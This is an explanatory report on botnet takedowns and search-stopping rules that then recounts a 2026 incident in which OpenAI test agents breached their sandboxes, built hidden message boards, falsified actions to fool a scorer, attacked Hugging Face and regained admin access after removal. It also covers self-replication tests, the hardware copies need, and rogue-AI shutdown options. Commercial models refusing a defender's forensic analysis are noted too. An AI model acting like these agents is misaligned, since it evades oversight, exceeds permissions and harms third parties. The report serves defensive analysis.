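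How developed a country's computing was and how much unlicensed software its people used together explained 78% of the variation in the peak, after allowing for how many people ran vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often switch off automatic updates, so Asghari and colleagues recommended sending security updates to everyone by default. In many countries, infections fell more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions, apparently because people with infected machines were slower than average to replace them.

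Providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer did any harm. The study argues that ignoring it was a mistake, since an infected machine is open to other attacks. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus in late 2014 also appeared in Conficker's records. Comparing the records day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses, lowered the overlap to 6%. That is still high for two programs that each infected a small percentage of internet users.

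Clean-up can be much faster when the internet provider restricts an infected customer's connection. Orçun Çetin of Delft University of Technology and colleagues studied customers of a medium-sized provider whose devices had caught Mirai, a program that has infected cameras, routers and video recorders since 2016, mostly through factory-set passwords. Their trial and a related observational study covered 220 customers. The provider quarantined some of them, so their connection led only to a page explaining the problem, and 92% of those infections were gone within 14 days. Customers who got only an email did no better than customers who got no warning.

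Between 58% and 74% of infections also disappeared when customers received no warning, probably because Mirai sits in a device's working memory and a restart erases it. A restarted device still has its weak password, and in the laboratory vulnerable devices caught Mirai again within minutes. Yet only 5% of the customers had another infection in the next five months, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Quarantine is very effective where providers will use it, but it costs them money and annoys their customers, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

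### Removing the program by remote command

Police can avoid relying on owners if they control the channel through which the units get their updates. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that spread through email attachments and installed other criminals' software. US authorities estimated that it had infected more than 1.6 million computers in the previous ten months. The police redirected the infected machines to their own servers and sent them an update that removed Emotet on 25 April.

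In November 2021, computers infected by TrickBot, a separate botnet, began installing a new version of Emotet. The clean-up had removed Emotet's units, but some of its operators were still free and could restart it from another botnet's machines. The models above don't account for new units arriving from outside the population, as these did. A defender who wants a system to stay gone may have to watch for its operators and their business partners as well as its units.

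PlugX is malware that gives an intruder remote control of a computer. US authorities attribute one version, which also spread on USB sticks, to hackers working for the Chinese government. Its original operators had apparently stopped using a server that many of its units still contacted. Sekoia, a French security company, took over the server's IP address in 2023 and saw connections from around 100,000 IP addresses a day. PlugX already had a command to delete itself, and Sekoia and French authorities offered other countries a way to use that command.

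In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had used this command to delete PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, under nine court warrants, the first issued in August 2024. The FBI first tested the command to confirm that it did not affect the computers' normal functions. The command could only reach machines that were contacting the server. Unplugged USB sticks stayed infected, and any one of them could start a new infection when someone plugged it in.

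### Aisuru, Kimwolf and their successors

The largest recent botnets consist of household devices, which their owners rarely update. Aisuru appeared in 2024 and by mid-2025 was flooding websites with record amounts of traffic. It grew especially fast just after the US authorities took down RapperBot, another botnet of this kind, in summer 2025. According to Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru*, the number of machines contacting Aisuru's servers each day rose from about 50,000 to nearly 200,000 within days. If that fourfold rise took a week, the botnet grew by about 20% a day, the rate in the examples above.

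Aisuru may have picked up devices that RapperBot had been using. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Kephart and White's model gives reason to expect it, because cleaning a machine without fixing its flaw makes it vulnerable again, so any botnet can take it over.

In October 2025, the operators of the Aisuru botnet used it to start a second botnet, Kimwolf, which mainly infects cheap Android television boxes. Kimwolf could reach devices inside home networks that a router normally shields. Black Lotus Labs, the research team at the network company Lumen, saw the number of new units rise by 300% in a week, and the total reached 800,000 by mid-October, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* (2026). Lumen blocked traffic to more than 550 of the two botnets' command servers over about four months, or four to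 five a day. Clubic reported that the operators had new servers working within hours of each block, which was fast enough to keep up with the defenders.

A fix for the weakness did more to slow Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the security company Synthient curbed Kimwolf's growth somewhat by disclosing on 2 January how it was spreading, but several other botnets then copied the method and competed for the same devices.

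On 19 March 2026, police in the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against four botnets: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reported that the botnets had infected more than three million devices. Investigators seized domain names and servers, while Canadian and German police targeted the suspected operators. The stated aim was to stop new infections and to limit or end the botnets' attacks. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a 23-year-old man was arrested in Ottawa two months later on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf.

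Kimwolf survived the March operation. In August, researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 described a seventh version that looks up its servers' addresses through the Ethereum blockchain and has a hidden Tor service as a backup. Unit 42 found this version on 3 February, as Paganini (2026) noted in *Kimwolf v7 Hides DDoS Traffic Behind Chrome Fingerprints and Ethereum*, so the operators had it running more than six weeks before the seizures. Bada (2026) made the same point in *Boîtiers Android TV*. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* presented the version as a response to police action, but given the dates, the operators may have been responding to the months of blocked servers instead. Either way, at least some units already had another way to find their operators when the March operation seized domains and servers.

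New botnets also keep appearing. Poireault (2026), in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*, reported one in August that reuses Mirai's code, ten years after Mirai first spread. As long as millions of devices have the same old flaws, another botnet can infect them after one is removed.

### After takedowns of DDoS-for-hire services

Many people who flood websites with traffic pay a site, often called a booter, a few tens of dollars a month to do it for them, rather than owning a botnet. Police have repeatedly seized these sites, and researchers have measured how the number of attacks changed afterwards. Booters are therefore one of the few cases where outsiders can say how long a takedown's effect lasted.

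Ben Collier and colleagues examined five years of attack records. Taking down a single booter brought a significant but brief fall in attacks. After the FBI seized several booter sites at once in December 2018 and charged people behind them, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect.

A later study, led by Anh Vu at Cambridge, followed a larger international operation that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back under new names, typically within a day, as did all those seized in a second wave, typically within two days. But the new sites got 80–90% fewer visitors, because customers had trouble finding them or no longer trusted them. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, the second had very little effect, and the overall reduction lasted about six weeks. The U.S. Department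 of Justice's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* acknowledges that booters have continued to proliferate.

Six weeks of fewer attacks helps the victims. But if the effect of each operation fades in six weeks, police who want a lasting reduction must repeat it about that often, which amounts to continuous removal. The weak effect of the second wave suggests that repetition alone may not be enough, since the remaining operators had learned to restart quickly.

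### Judging whether any units remain

A defender who has removed every known unit still has to decide whether there are others. Finding nothing is evidence that nothing is there, but how strong it is depends on how often the search would have found a unit that was there. If p is the chance before searching that units remain, and each search would find them with probability d, then after n clean searches the chance is

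$$P_n = \frac{p\,(1-d)^n}{p\,(1-d)^n + (1-p)}$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that units remain. If each search would find them half the time, five searches that find nothing lower the chance to about 0.3%. If the units are dormant and each search would find them only 5% of the time, five such searches lower it only to about 8%, and the defender would need 68 to reach 0.3%.

The formula also assumes that the searches are independent. Five searches with the same scanner usually aren't, because a scanner that can't recognise a unit will miss it every time. Suppose that if units remain, there is a 20% chance that they are of a kind the scanner never detects. Then the chance that units remain can't fall below about 2.2%, even after a thousand clean scans. A different method, such as looking for unexplained traffic or inspecting a random sample of machines by hand, would add much more evidence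 than another scan.

A defender can measure d by planting harmless test units and seeing how many the search finds. The test units have to resemble the real ones that might be left. If the test units are active and the real ones are dormant, the test will make the search look much better than it is.

Waiting can also make remaining units easier to detect. One active unit with a replacement rate of 0.2 becomes about 400 in a month if nobody removes any, and a search with a 5% chance of spotting each of them would almost certainly find at least one. Finding none after a month is therefore strong evidence that no active, growing units remain, but hardly any evidence against units that are waiting for a date or a signal.

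### When to stop looking

People who remove invasive plants and animals face the same decision. A weed's seeds can survive in the ground for years, so a field with no visible plants may still contain the weed. Tracey Regan and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Ecology Letters* that programmes often declared success at an arbitrary 95% or 99% confidence that the weed was gone. They proposed weighing the cost of another survey against the damage the weed would do if it escaped because people stopped looking too early.

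A simple version of the rule is to keep searching as long as the expected saving from one more search is larger than its cost. If a search costs c and a missed system would do damage L, the defender stops when

$$P_n < \frac{c}{d\,L}$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that units remain, each search costs £50,000 and would find remaining units half the time, and a revived system would do £20 million of damage. The defender should stop when the chance that units remain is below 0.5%, which takes five searches that find nothing. If the possible damage were £20 billion, it would take 15. Damage a thousand times greater justifies only ten more searches because each search that finds nothing halves the remaining risk, provided the searches are independent.

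Suppose the units are dormant and each search has a 5% chance of detecting them. For damage of £20 million, the rule is to stop after 15 clean searches, even though there is still almost a 5% chance that units remain. More searches of that kind are not worth their cost, so the sensible response is to pay for a better search method, or to leave the containment in place and keep watching.

Regan and colleagues applied their rule to bitterweed, a poisonous plant, in Australia and found that the eradication effort had gone on searching for longer than the costs justified. Weeds are easier to eradicate in one respect, because their buried seeds gradually die, whereas a dormant program lasts as long as the machine that holds it. The slow decline of Conficker shows that this can be a long time.

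The rule also covers only units that already exist. Between May and October 2021, a defender could have searched for working copies of Emotet every month, found none and stopped looking. It would have been reasonable to conclude that no working copies were left, but Emotet returned in November.

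## AI agents running on many machines

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack nobody had authorised. No single agent was essential to the attack, but every agent ran on OpenAI's computers, so one company could have stopped them all. OpenAI began stopping them on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible.

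### The agents and their message board

Two reports from August 2026 contain most of the evidence. OpenAI wrote one about its own investigation. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Two METR staff members wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw. Each worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and was supposed to have no contact with the internet or other agents. But all the sandboxes got their software from the same internal package store, and agents discovered they could leave one another notes there.

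OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the public model's safeguards against hacking.

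Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but believed that a scoring program would check their methods. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's report emphasizes their search for ready-made solutions more than METR does.

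The group had organisers, but other agents could take over their work. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newer agent, PHASEONE[big], which had the same task and a much larger computing budget. METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July, but only about 5% two days later, when other coordinators were more active. In another case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, so a teammate announced a countdown and replaced the file when no one objected. The first agent later returned and accepted the change.

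Any agent could post to the board under any name. Before 13 July, a defender who knew about the board could perhaps have used this to post false instructions, much as defenders gave GameOver Zeus's machines false contacts. That day, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. Even afterwards, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

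### Early signs and the second message board

OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym agents scanning the internal network and using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
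| 5 July | After the package store crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intruder | Locked the agents out |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's public announcement | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity linked to the package store | Began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
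| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

The early signals reached people who could have acted on them. In June, responders traced the activity to the right test and found the message board. But OpenAI reports that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered. They treated the incident as a compromised server and let the tests resume on 7 July.

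The rebuilt package store came online early on 6 July without the old messages, and OpenAI had blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator control. At 16:01 UTC on 8 July, agents posted the first message on a new board, using a different feature of the same store. That was about 63 hours after the rebuild and 19 hours after the first agents in METR's data began running. Later that day, another agent, unaware of the first board, set up what became the main one. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

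Deleting the board did not remove the conditions that had produced it. The new agents still had a shared place to write, and many again had impossible tasks. OpenAI had also trained the research model while agents were using the earlier board, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. The new agents therefore did not need a surviving contact list to find one another. Machines infected with Conficker similarly scan for new contacts after losing the old ones.

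### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. The 11 agents that METR rated as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. METR doesn't know why, but it thinks an outside process probably killed them.

The attack continued on a smaller scale. OpenAI's timeline shows agents collecting more of Hugging Face's credentials that afternoon, then joining its private network late in the evening. Just before 01:00 on 13 July, more than 23 hours after the mass stop, agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code. Hugging Face then locked them out and asked Modal, a cloud company, to remove them from a customer's hacked sandbox they had been using as a base. Some agents reported on the board that their credentials had stopped working. Another assumed a service was overloaded and decided to wait.

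Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits monitoring that uses AI to pick out serious alerts. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, but Hugging Face said that AI agents let an attacker try more routes and replace failed ones faster. Blocking most attempts may therefore not be enough to stop a group of agents that can keep trying.

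Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyse the attack, completing the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to help because the records contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers, and advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

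The agents remained active inside OpenAI after losing access to Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key and tools that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator control. Stopping the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because the key and tools were still available to any new agent.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and disabled 311 areas of the store that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Although OpenAI owned all the computers, it took until 29 July to shut down another version that it had missed.

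### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has restricted internet access from its research computers and now requires untrusted agents to run in stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network control. It has also extended automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning and actions. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. Staff are on call at all hours for the most serious alerts, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

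When the report appeared, OpenAI was still building a tool to stop every test of a given kind across the company, and a system to end a test automatically if nobody answered an alert.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what to look for. In early experiments, giving agents the instructions and software from OpenAI's public coding product cut their tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. Still, a hundredfold reduction in 700 attackers would leave seven, and those seven could recruit other agents, as happened in July.

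### Limits of the evidence

The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied events from 26 June to 13 July, focusing almost entirely on 7 July onwards. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their scope excluded the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's response. Most of what is known about that response therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

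OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but METR said that nothing removed was important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

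METR estimates that the records cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the records contained actions that agents had falsified while testing ways to deceive the scoring program. All the examples METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. The model made mistakes, tended to accept the agents' view of events, and had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that it lied but could not be sure. OpenAI also had more than seven billion log entries to examine, according to SC Media (2026).

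Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. METR reported that OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the intended flaw, and that the agents discussed this rule at length while trying to get around it.

### Where the models were running

To Hugging Face, the attack seemed to come from many short-lived sandboxes and several public services, and the company could not tell whether a commercial or an open model was behind it. But the agents installed only small control programs on Hugging Face's machines, and OpenAI's report describes no copy of either model running outside OpenAI's own computers.

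The agents were therefore interchangeable, but they all needed OpenAI's computers for every step of their reasoning. Without those computers, the control programs on Hugging Face's machines would have received no new commands. In botnet terms, the attack had a central server. Neither company realised this until 20 July, although OpenAI's package store appeared by name in the evidence Hugging Face had collected.

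The incident shows that a large group of agents can form without anyone planning it, share what it learns and survive the loss of its coordinators. But it isn't evidence that such a group could support itself, because OpenAI provided all the computing and the agents never had to earn money or hide from the company that ran them. They tried to open accounts at Hugging Face, but OpenAI found no sign that they succeeded.

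### Tests of self-replication

An agent could escape this dependency by copying a model's weights to a machine that the model's developer does not control. *RepliBench*, an early set of tests published by the UK's AI Security Institute in April 2025, examined the necessary steps separately, including obtaining money and computing power, copying weights, and keeping a copy running. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it had such a chance in nine of the 20 groups. The models were weakest at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

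A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research group Palisade combined several of these steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Agents had to break into a vulnerable machine on a network, then install and start a working copy of a model with the same instructions. The team used four kinds of security flaw.

| Model running the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
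| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Opus 4 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Opus 4.6 | 81% |

The Qwen agents could copy their own models because the weights of both Qwen models are publicly available. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 installed Qwen's weights instead of their own. Opus 4.6's 81% success rate therefore measures how well it could start a chain of copies. A Qwen model, which succeeds much less often, would have to carry out each later attack.

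Air and colleagues found that a successful copy could then attack another machine, so their results are relevant to the replacement rate. If 33% of attacks succeed, each copy has to attack more than three suitable machines, on average, before defenders remove it, or the population shrinks. If 6% succeed, each copy has to attack about 17.

These rates apply only to machines that have a flaw the agent can exploit and enough computing power to run the copy. They do not measure the chance of finding such a machine on the open internet, where most web servers lack a powerful AI processor. They also do not measure how long a copy would last once the machine's owner noticed something using the processor.

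### The hardware a copy needs

The memory needed to hold a model's weights, in bytes, is

$$M = \frac{N\,b}{8}$$

where N is the number of parameters, the individual numbers in the model, and b is the number of bits used to store each one. Many models use 16 bits. Compressing them to four bits cuts the memory by three-quarters, usually at some cost in quality. The table gives the results for the two Qwen models and a model with a trillion parameters, along with the time needed to send each one over a connection of 100 megabits per second.

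| Model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Time to send at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | 72 minutes |
| 122 billion parameters | 244 GB | 61 GB | 5.4 hours |
| One trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | 44 hours |

The smallest of these models fits on one A100, the data-centre processor that Palisade used, which has up to 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest would fill 25 A100s if each of its weights were stored in 16 bits. A model also needs some memory for the text it is working on.

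Small organisations are increasingly able to run large open models. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers, each with 128 gigabytes of memory, could run GLM-5.2. The reader gave no speed measurements.

A model produces text one token (a short word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's weights from memory. An A100 reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so with 54 gigabytes of weights it can produce at most about 37 tokens a second for a single agent. Serving several agents at once raises the total number of tokens per second.

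If no single machine can hold the model, several can each hold some of its layers and pass intermediate results along a chain. Little data travels between them, typically tens of kilobytes per token, but each token must go through the whole chain before the next can start. With ten machines and a delay of 50 milliseconds at each step, a token takes at least half a second. An agent would then need almost six days to produce a million tokens, compared with about seven and a half hours at the A100's limit. Many agents in the Hugging Face attack had records of several million tokens, but part of that was text they read, which a model can process much faster than it can produce text.

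In tests of Petals, a 2022 system for splitting a model across computers on the internet, network delay slowed the model more than reduced bandwidth did. Alexander Borzunov and colleagues split a model with 176 billion parameters across three servers. Reducing the connection from one gigabit per second to 100 megabits lowered the speed only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens a second. Adding a 100-millisecond delay reduced it to 1.23. On 14 real machines in Europe and North America, the model produced about 0.8 tokens a second. Newer models that use only some of their parameters for each token would need less calculation, but delays between distant machines would still slow them down.

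A model split across machines is also easier to stop, unless it has spare machines. A group that wanted to be hard to shut down would therefore do better with many complete copies of a smaller model, even if each copy was less capable.

### Could hidden groups of agents survive?

In November 2024, METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which considered agents that spread outside anyone's control. It argued that they could earn money from online fraud, and estimated that taking 5% of the market for email scams against businesses would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It also argued that the agents could buy or rent processors through shell companies or human helpers, then run in many small, hidden clusters that authorities might find impractical to shut down. The paper's authors disagreed about how important this threat was.

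At $2 an hour per processor, $100 million would rent about 5,700 processors for a year. Spread over 700 sites, that is about eight per site, or roughly one standard AI server. Each server might draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as eight average American homes, which would be unusual in a flat but ordinary in an office or small data centre. If authorities had an independent 90% chance of finding each site, about 70 would remain, and each could hold complete copies.

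There are good reasons to doubt that agents could get that far. They would have to compete with established criminals, and victims and banks would adapt to the fraud. They would have to buy processors before the fraud earned any money, and agents using stolen machines would lose some whenever owners noticed the heavy load. Investigators who found one shell company might find others through its suppliers or payments. All the sites would probably run the same model and similar software, so they would share any flaws. The 90% figure is too simple because one discovery could expose many sites at once.

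METR's argument is strongest for a capable open model, since nobody has to steal its weights. The tests by Air and colleagues make the copying step much more plausible than it was in 2024. Neither those tests nor the Hugging Face attack provides evidence about earning money or staying hidden. Crawley and Tanaka's population model, in which a group may need a minimum size to grow, is another reason for uncertainty.

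### Comparing the defender's options

| Measure | Who can use it | What it can stop | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking credentials | The owner of the accounts | Access through those accounts | The agents and any other way in |
| Provider-side shutdown | The company running the model | Every agent that uses its computers | Copies elsewhere, and keys or notes the agents left |
| Customer checks | Cloud companies | Agents renting machines under a false identity | Agents on hacked machines or with human helpers |
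| Automatic stops | The company running the agents | Agents that the monitoring flags | Behaviour the monitoring does not recognise |

Revoking credentials is quick and harms few bystanders, but defenders must find every credential that the agents hold. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the whole board. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, but the agents found another way in about three days later. Hugging Face had more success when it combined replacing credentials with closing the flaws and rebuilding machines.

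Provider-side shutdown is the strongest measure against agents that use a company's hosted model, since the company can stop them without finding each one. The company must first know that the agents are its own, which in July took a week after Hugging Face locked them out. AI companies could shorten the delay by agreeing on a way for victims to send them attackers' addresses and stolen credentials to check against their records. A provider can do nothing about agents that run an open model on their own machines, which may leave defenders with much blunter measures, such as shutting down parts of the internet.

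Identity checks on customers would make it harder for agents to rent machines. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, and *RepliBench* found that models were weak at passing such checks. But a human accomplice could pass the checks on an agent's behalf. The checks also would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents used a sandbox that a genuine Modal customer had already rented.

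Automatic stops have an advantage against large groups because the defender needs to notice only one member to start an investigation. If monitoring had a 1% chance of flagging each of 700 attackers, independently, the chance of missing them all would be about 0.1%. But agents running the same model may all behave in a way that the monitoring fails to recognise. False alarms are also a problem. If monitoring wrongly flags one harmless agent in 1,000 each day, a company with 20,000 agents would stop 20 of them daily, and staff might come to ignore the alerts.

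The biggest benefit of an automatic stop may be its speed. OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes for an alert to reach staff and another 30 for them to rule out a false alarm. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, an agent can copy out a model with 27 billion parameters in about seven minutes, and one with a trillion parameters in about four and a half hours. Limiting how much data can leave a company's research computers gives staff more time to stop an agent before a copy is running elsewhere.

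## Shutting off computing, networks and power as a last resort

If a defender can't find the units of a hostile system one by one, the remaining choice is to cut off something they all need, such as electricity or a network. This also cuts off everyone else who depends on it. Redirecting GameOver Zeus's machines harmed almost nobody, because only infected machines used the botnet's contact lists. But a hostile AI system might share its power supply with a hospital and its network with a bank.

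No government is known to have shut down infrastructure on a large scale to stop a hostile program, so the evidence comes from analysis and role-play. Most of it concerns "rogue AI", or AI that acts outside human control.

### Three options for one country acting alone

In the RAND report *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three drastic ways to stop a rogue AI: nuclear explosions in space that damage electronics, a shutdown of the whole internet, and AI programs that attack the rogue AI. He assumed that the rogue AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government.

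Vermeer included only options that the United States could carry out alone, quickly and worldwide. He therefore excluded cutting the power to particular data centres, separating parts of a network, and trying to deter or persuade the AI. He also excluded bombing power stations and using microwave weapons, because he thought both would be difficult on a global scale. His conclusions therefore apply to the hardest case. A rogue AI that ran in a dozen known data centres would be vulnerable to the measures he excluded.

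### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires on the ground. The fast first part of the pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. That puts about 500 volts across a one-centimetre conductor, which could be enough to destroy small components attached to it. Equipment on long cables picks up higher voltages. The field stops getting stronger above a certain explosive power, so using a bigger bomb adds little.

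Inside a windowless building with metal walls, the pulse's field is ten times weaker, so the same conductor would pick up about 50 volts. Concrete and masonry give less protection, but still a significant amount. Many modern devices have some protection against static electricity, which also helps against the pulse. Vermeer concluded that nobody could know how much damage an attack would do without carrying one out, and that large computing facilities may be among the better shielded targets.

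The pulse from one explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimated that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States at that strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover between explosions, so a rogue AI might be able to react before the attack was over.

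The pulse could do more harm to the power grid than to the computers, because a slower part of it can damage the equipment that transmits electricity. Losing the grid might cut off the AI's power, but people would also lose the electricity, communications and computers they needed to fight whatever survived. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer thought it extremely unlikely that an attack could meet all the conditions for success. If the defender knew where the targets were, cutting off their power would be better.

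### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies. Vermeer looked at three ways of shutting down the internet.

The first attacks routing, the system that decides which way data travels. The internet consists of many separately run networks, which announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. If all the biggest "backbone" companies withdrew their announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But there is no published list of these companies, and most are probably based outside the United States. Monitoring systems would notice the change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also set up new routes through smaller networks it controlled.

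A newer security system called BGPSec could make routing easier to shut down. Networks that use it check one another's announcements against digital certificates that ultimately depend on five regional registries, so anyone who controlled the registries' keys could make those networks reject valid routes. Few networks use BGPSec yet, so a defender with the keys would have little control over routing today.

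Domain names are an easier target. The system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations. Nine of the organisations are in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the 13 servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and many other machines store the information they provide. Without the root servers, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day.

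Shutting down the domain name system would hurt people more than it would hurt a rogue AI, because a program can store numerical addresses and use those instead of domain names, as peer-to-peer botnets already do.

Physical disconnection is harder to get round, but the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. A small share of these carries most of the traffic. By one estimate, 50–70% of internet traffic in 2016 passed through the data centres of a single county in Virginia. Vermeer thought disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. But land routes, satellites and private cables would remain. In Wu and Neumueller's simulation, the Bitcoin network kept more than half its nodes even with 98% of undersea cables gone.

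Slower connections would interfere with copying much more than with coordination. A model that takes 72 minutes to send at 100 megabits per second would take five days at one megabit per second, but a short message would still arrive almost immediately. If the AI already had enough copies, slowing connections would do little to stop them working together.

Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. Its copies would still exist, and people would have to find and remove them without using the internet.

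### AI that hunts the rogue AI

Vermeer's third option is to send programs into the machines the rogue AI is using. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. The other kind, "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete the rogue AI's copies.

Both would need to be very good at breaking into computers. Vermeer assumes that defenders would have this ability by then, since the rogue AI would have it too. The vermin would also have to keep rewriting themselves as the rogue AI learned to block them. Their designers could build in a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find and use it first.

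A more serious problem is that the hunter must be capable enough to defeat an opponent that adapts, yet remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict. The hunter might lose if its designers limited what it could do, but removing the limits might leave the defender with two rogue AIs. The hunter would have the important advantage of being able to use whole data centres openly, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power.

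Vermeer considers these programs more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. He suggests they could be used first, followed by an internet shutdown, with nuclear explosions only if everything else failed. This order is practical because a hunter that spreads over the internet can't reach its targets once the internet is down. But while the connection stays open, the rogue AI can also spread, so the hunter has to delete copies faster than new ones appear. It would also have to break into millions of strangers' computers, which raises the same ethical objection as remote disinfection, on a much larger scale.

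### Matching the shutdown to the threat

Gruetzemacher (2026), who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, takes a broader approach in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. The paper starts from what an AI system needs to survive and lists five kinds of infrastructure, roughly from the least to the most harmful to shut down: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. An AI would need all five to operate worldwide, but might survive in one area with fewer.

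The framework has three severity classes, numbered 0 to 2, and two types of cause. In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately resists human control. An accidental incident results from how systems interact, for example when many AI systems compete for electricity or money faster than people can intervene.

| Class | How far the shutdown goes | Measures for an accident | Measures against an adversary |
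|---|---|---|---|
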